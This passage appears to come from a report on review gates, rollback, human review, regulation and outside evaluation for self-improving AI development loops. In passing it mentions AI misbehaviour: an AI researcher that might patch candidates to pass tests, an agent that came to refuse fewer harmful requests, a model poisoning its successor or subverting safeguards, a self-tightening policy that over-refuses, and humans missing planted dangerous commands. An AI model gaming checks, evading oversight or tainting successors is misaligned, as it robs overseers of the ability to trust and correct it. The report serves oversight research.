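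With that correlation, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of questions and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of what the panel had lost to the correlation. People disagree about many of the questions, so the correlation could be different for clear-cut defects in code.

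Replacing one judge with a different kind of scoring model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models make correlated errors. Possible reasons include shared training data and unwritten conventions that every automated judge misreads.

A second model can still be useful as a reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 per cent. This was not significantly more than two reviews by the outside model found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the writing model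 reviewing its own work. Some records of the writing model's reviews were also of doubtful origin, and Song excluded one run for that reason.

Gates are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence. A program's output, a database record and a user's answer are three separate sources, whereas three judges reading the same summary share one. A team can measure how much two gates' misses overlap by planting known defects and counting how many get past each gate and how many get past both. If the team plants 100 defects, each gate misses 20, and 15 get past both, the second gate catches only five of the 20 that the first missed.

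### Rules that the loop may tighten but not loosen

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes six invariants, rules that must stay true through every change. Soni built them into Antahkarana, an open system for running agents. Three of them matter most for a development loop. Every action must pass through a single control point, which issues a one-time permit. The system may tighten its own policy, but only a person can loosen it. Developers must write the acceptance test for a new feature before the feature itself, so that nobody can fit the test to the result. The other three rules require a tamper-evident log of every decision, control by content hashes instead of the content itself, and no overhead from features that are switched off.

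To check the control point, Soni built a simplified model of the system and had a program examine all 291 states the model can reach. None allowed an action without a permit. A broken program could also report no violations, so Soni tested it on models with deliberate faults, and it caught each of them. In one model, an action could bypass the control point, and the program found the violation in four steps. Any team can do the same by occasionally sending a known bad candidate through its gates.

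A later version of the system also improves its own abilities. Its gate accepts a change only if the change brings a verified gain on fresh test cases and can be reversed in one step. The improver cannot edit the gate, and the model's confidence does not count as evidence. In a trial, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 per cent. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

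The trial is weak evidence because a gate that requires higher accuracy and ignores confidence will reject those two candidates almost by definition. A more demanding trial would include candidates that raise measured accuracy without improving the system. The exhaustive check covers the permit logic but not the learned scores that help decide whether to issue a permit. All the results also come from Soni's own tests, as Soni acknowledges.

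The one-way rule can also do harm, because a system that only tightens its policy will refuse more and more legitimate requests unless people keep reviewing proposals to loosen it. Guo and colleagues found that stricter tests are not always better either, in a setup where agents could tighten their own tests but not loosen them.

### An acceptance rule fixed before the search

*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a different design on a larger search. An AI acting as researcher looked for ways to make Pi, a harness for coding agents, cheaper to run without making the agent less capable. Before the search began, the team fixed the measures of ability, the permitted loss on each and the measures of cost, and kept them all out of the AI's control. A candidate had to pass two gates. The first required every measure of ability to stay within its permitted loss, and the second required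 at least one measure of cost to improve.

The search started from 152 proposed directions and used 535 test environments. Each candidate that survived was frozen and then tested on 11 tasks from EdgeBench, a separate benchmark. Candidates that failed were rejected, and the AI researcher never received the results, so it could not patch a candidate to pass. The team kept another 40 EdgeBench tasks for the final evaluation. Four changes survived. One of them lets the agent edit a file and run a test in a single request instead of two.

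The combined changes cut the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on EdgeBench by a third, from $1,339 to $894, but the average score also fell, from 44.8 to 42.0. With Opus 5, which the search had not used, the cost fell by about a third and the score fell from 44.8 to 42.2. On Terminal-Bench 4, the agent solved 15 of 63 tasks instead of 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, and a team that wants cheaper agents may accept a 6 per cent lower score. But Liu and colleagues also plan to start the next search from the improved harness. If five successive searches each kept 93.7 per cent of the previous score, the fifth harness would retain only 72 per cent of the original score. Freezing the rule stops the optimiser from changing the tolerance during one search. To prevent drift across several searches, the team would also have to keep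 comparing new harnesses with the original Pi.

Liu and colleagues also report a version that scores higher than Pi, 47.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.5 with Opus 5. This result is less reliable than the other published results because, for each model, they picked whichever of four single changes had the highest EdgeBench score, so part of the gain may be luck.

### Lineage records and the limits of rollback

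When a bad change gets through, the team has to know what to restore and what else the change has affected. The lineage record of each promotion should include the parent version, the full edit, the data batches, the reward, the exact judge and its prompt, the test results, and whoever or whatever approved it. As with test logs, the system that runs the loop should write this record, not the agent.

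*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes making an agent's rules part of its log, so that a change to them is logged like any other event. Someone can then replay a run as it was before the change and find where the behaviour diverged. This is promising for debugging, but nobody has yet tested it on an agent that improves itself.

Rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It works well for a prompt or an adapter that has only answered questions, but badly once other models have used a version's output. Suppose a loop promotes version 12, and three rounds later the team discovers that it misstates drug doses. By then, version 12 has written 30,000 training examples, scored 50,000 answers from another model and added 40 notes to a shared memory. Versions 13 to 15 have trained on the examples, and the other model has trained on the answers that version 12 approved. Restoring version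 11 takes a minute, but it doesn't correct the examples, scores and notes, or the models already trained on version 12's output.

The team has to follow the lineage record forwards from version 12 to everything that used its output. It then has to remove the examples and notes and retrain each affected model from a version that predates them. Filtering out the wrong doses is not enough, because examples that look clean can still pass a model's traits to a successor with the same starting weights. If retraining costs too much, the team can repair the affected models and test them again, but these repairs are often only partly effective.

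Some effects cannot be undone. Users may have published the faulty answers, other companies may have trained on them, and an agent may have sent emails or deleted files. A waiting period limits the damage. If most faults are found within two weeks, the loop can exclude a new version's output from every training set for that long, so that an ordinary rollback is still enough.

### What people miss when they review everything

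The number of changes is outgrowing the people available to review them, which makes human review a less dependable safeguard where automatic gates fail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. The company reached the target after ten months, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Within months of management setting the target, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

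The company did not undo more changes than before, which suggests that quality held up. But that measure counts only faults that someone noticed, and nobody would have undone a code change because of a habit like the goblins.

The same pattern appears in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that open-source projects for AI development had less human review where there was more evidence of automation.

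People who do review can also trust a machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review tool that lets people approve with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection creates the same imbalance in effort.

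Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures how little routine approval can achieve. The company's coding agent used to ask permission before many of its actions, and users approved 97 per cent of these requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. They stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

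Adding the testers as a second gate would also have helped little. The classifier stopped all but six of the 143 commands they stopped, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live product. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, though it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

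Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its single actions. They will have rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently read them.

### Where to spend reviewers' time

Suppose a loop produces 500 changes a week, ten of them harmful, and reviewers have 500 minutes to check them. If they spend a minute on each change and catch 14 per cent of the harmful ones, as the testers did, they stop 1.4 a week on average. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of 50 changes, they might catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see. Fifty changes chosen at random would include one harmful change on average, so the reviewers would stop only 0.8 a week. But if automatic checks pick out the 50 riskiest changes, and six of those are harmful, the reviewers would stop 4.8.

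Random samples are still necessary, because they are the only way to learn what the automatic checks fail to flag. Each week, the reviewers could read the 40 riskiest changes and ten chosen at random from the rest. If they catch 80 per cent of the harmful changes they read, and find none in the random group over 30 weeks, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.3 per cent of the unflagged changes were harmful.

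Some changes should reach a person however safe they look:

- any change to a test, judge, reward or acceptance rule, because every later decision depends on it
- a change that loosens a safety rule or gives the system new tools, data or permissions
- the removal of a safeguard, even if no score changes
- an exception for a candidate that failed a gate
- an action that rollback cannot undo, such as deleting data
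- a release, or the first use of a new model to write data, score answers or edit code for its successor

For these decisions, the reviewer needs the edit itself, the results for each category, and a comparison with a fixed earlier version. The proposer's summary is not enough, because it can leave out whatever the proposer overlooked. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the loop and enough time to use it.

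Teams should measure their reviewers as they measure a judge, by occasionally planting a harmful change in the queue and recording whether anyone stops it. The loop must be unable to apply the planted change, even if reviewers approve it. If reviewers miss most of the planted changes late in the day but few in the morning, shorter review sessions will help more than another approval step.

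## What laws and laboratory rules require before a change is released

A team chooses most of its own review gates. The law requires a few more, mainly when a product reaches customers, and companies have promised others for models they use only internally.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate, and is retrained every month on the hospital's records. When a warning is right and a nurse treats the patient in time, the patient stays stable, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The next version learns not to warn nurses in such cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives, so that data differs from the data it was tested on.

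Article 15(4) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loop that remains. The article does not specify a method or a numerical limit. For the monitor, clinicians could label a sample of warnings by whether the patient needed treatment, regardless of what happened afterwards.

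The Act's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* also include testing before release, against metrics and thresholds the developer set beforehand. The main rule for later changes, in Articles 3(23) and 43(4), covers substantial modification. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer specified in the original documentation do not count as substantial. The monitor's monthly retraining could therefore go ahead within limits documented at the start.

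Developers carry out their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, so the company that wants a change also decides whether it passes. The definition also sets no limit on the combined effect of small changes, so a long series of minor updates might never trigger a new assessment, even though the system must stay accurate throughout its life.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

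The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A loop can therefore run through 200 rounds of unreviewed changes before the high-risk rules apply to the result.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has waived this for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan authorised by the agency. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for an AI device, including a device that software updates automatically. The recommendations are not binding. The current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the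 same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned and the performance each should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

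A plan for the hospital monitor might allow monthly retraining to reduce false alarms in adults. A new version could go live without a new submission if, on a test set, it catches at least 90 per cent of deteriorating patients and raises at most ten false alarms per 100 patient-days. A version that catches only 88 per cent would not be released, even if it raised just four false alarms. A version for children would need a new submission. The impact assessment should mention that successful warnings can look like false alarms, so a monitor that stopped giving those warnings would score better on a test set with the hospital's automatic labels.

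Under the FDA guidance, test data should be independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from different sites. But if the same test set is used repeatedly, inadequate versions can still pass by chance. If the set contains 200 patients who deteriorated, a version whose true detection rate is 88 per cent will reach the 90 per cent mark about 23 per cent of the time. If four such versions are tested and their results are independent, at least one will pass about 64 per cent of the time. A plan for an automated loop should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set a minimum score.

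One rule in the same law guards against gradual decline from one device to the next. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Any decline across the older device's updates therefore cannot lower the standard for the new one. To prevent decline within a single device, the plan itself has to require a comparison of each update with a fixed standard, such as the 90 per cent threshold.

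### What triggers a new evaluation inside a laboratory

No law in the EU or the United States requires a laboratory to pass a test or obtain approval before it applies an automated change to an unreleased model, but some come close. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

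Whether anyone evaluates such a change therefore depends mostly on the laboratory's own safety framework. Companies revise these frameworks often, but the 2025 versions illustrate different kinds of trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A series of small changes would eventually trigger an assessment. If each version raises effective compute by 35 per cent, the fifth is about 4.5 times the starting level, so it needs one. If the policy had compared each version only with its predecessor, none would have reached the fourfold threshold.

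OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked AI self-improvement as a risk category. It covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the capability frontier, and it covered incremental updates if they unexpectedly increased a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

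These triggers mostly respond to increases in capability, but many faults in a development loop do not make a model more capable. The goblin habit did not, and a trigger based on training compute would have missed the agent that refused fewer harmful requests after storing notes on its successes.

Evaluations at fixed intervals avoid this problem because they happen no matter how small the changes have been. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A loop can still complete many rounds between assessments.

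Thresholds also depend on measurements that are open to interpretation. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a company's duties began at 2, evidence like this could not settle whether they applied.

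### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests only the finished model cannot see most of the loop that produced it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to poison its successor.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so outsiders will examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require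 redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

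OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards | Six people for four months; remarks by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publication |
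| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

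Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms each organisation works under, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the other evaluators' terms. The work is relevant to failures in a development loop. For instance, Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests miss the behaviour they are meant to detect. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report, but the public will not learn what Transluce finds about internal-only models, which are the most likely to be helping build a successor.

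OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

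The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since a training method that explains a risk may also be valuable to a rival. Even so, the evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a change, so these arrangements can expose a bad review gate but can't serve as one.

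### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legal limit on how soon a new model may work on its successor. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other principles for legislation as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier of development.

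Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much such a wait helps depends on how quickly people find faults. At a hypothetical rate of half the remaining faults every 30 days, testers would find 28 per cent in 14 days, 75 per cent in 60 and 88 per cent in 90. Some faults take longer. OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit about four months after first seeing it clearly, even though millions of people were using the models.

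Critics object mainly that the wait is too short to slow AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI systems are improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the US lead over China is much shorter, Lifland would pause AI research and seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

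Anthropic's commitment ends after 14 days regardless of test results, so by itself it is a delay, not a review gate. It would be a review gate if the model also had to pass stated tests before starting work on its successor. The commitment also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a weaker model that writes training data for a stronger one, as Claude Sonnet 5 did for an early Claude Opus 4.8, could start work at once and pass on its faults.
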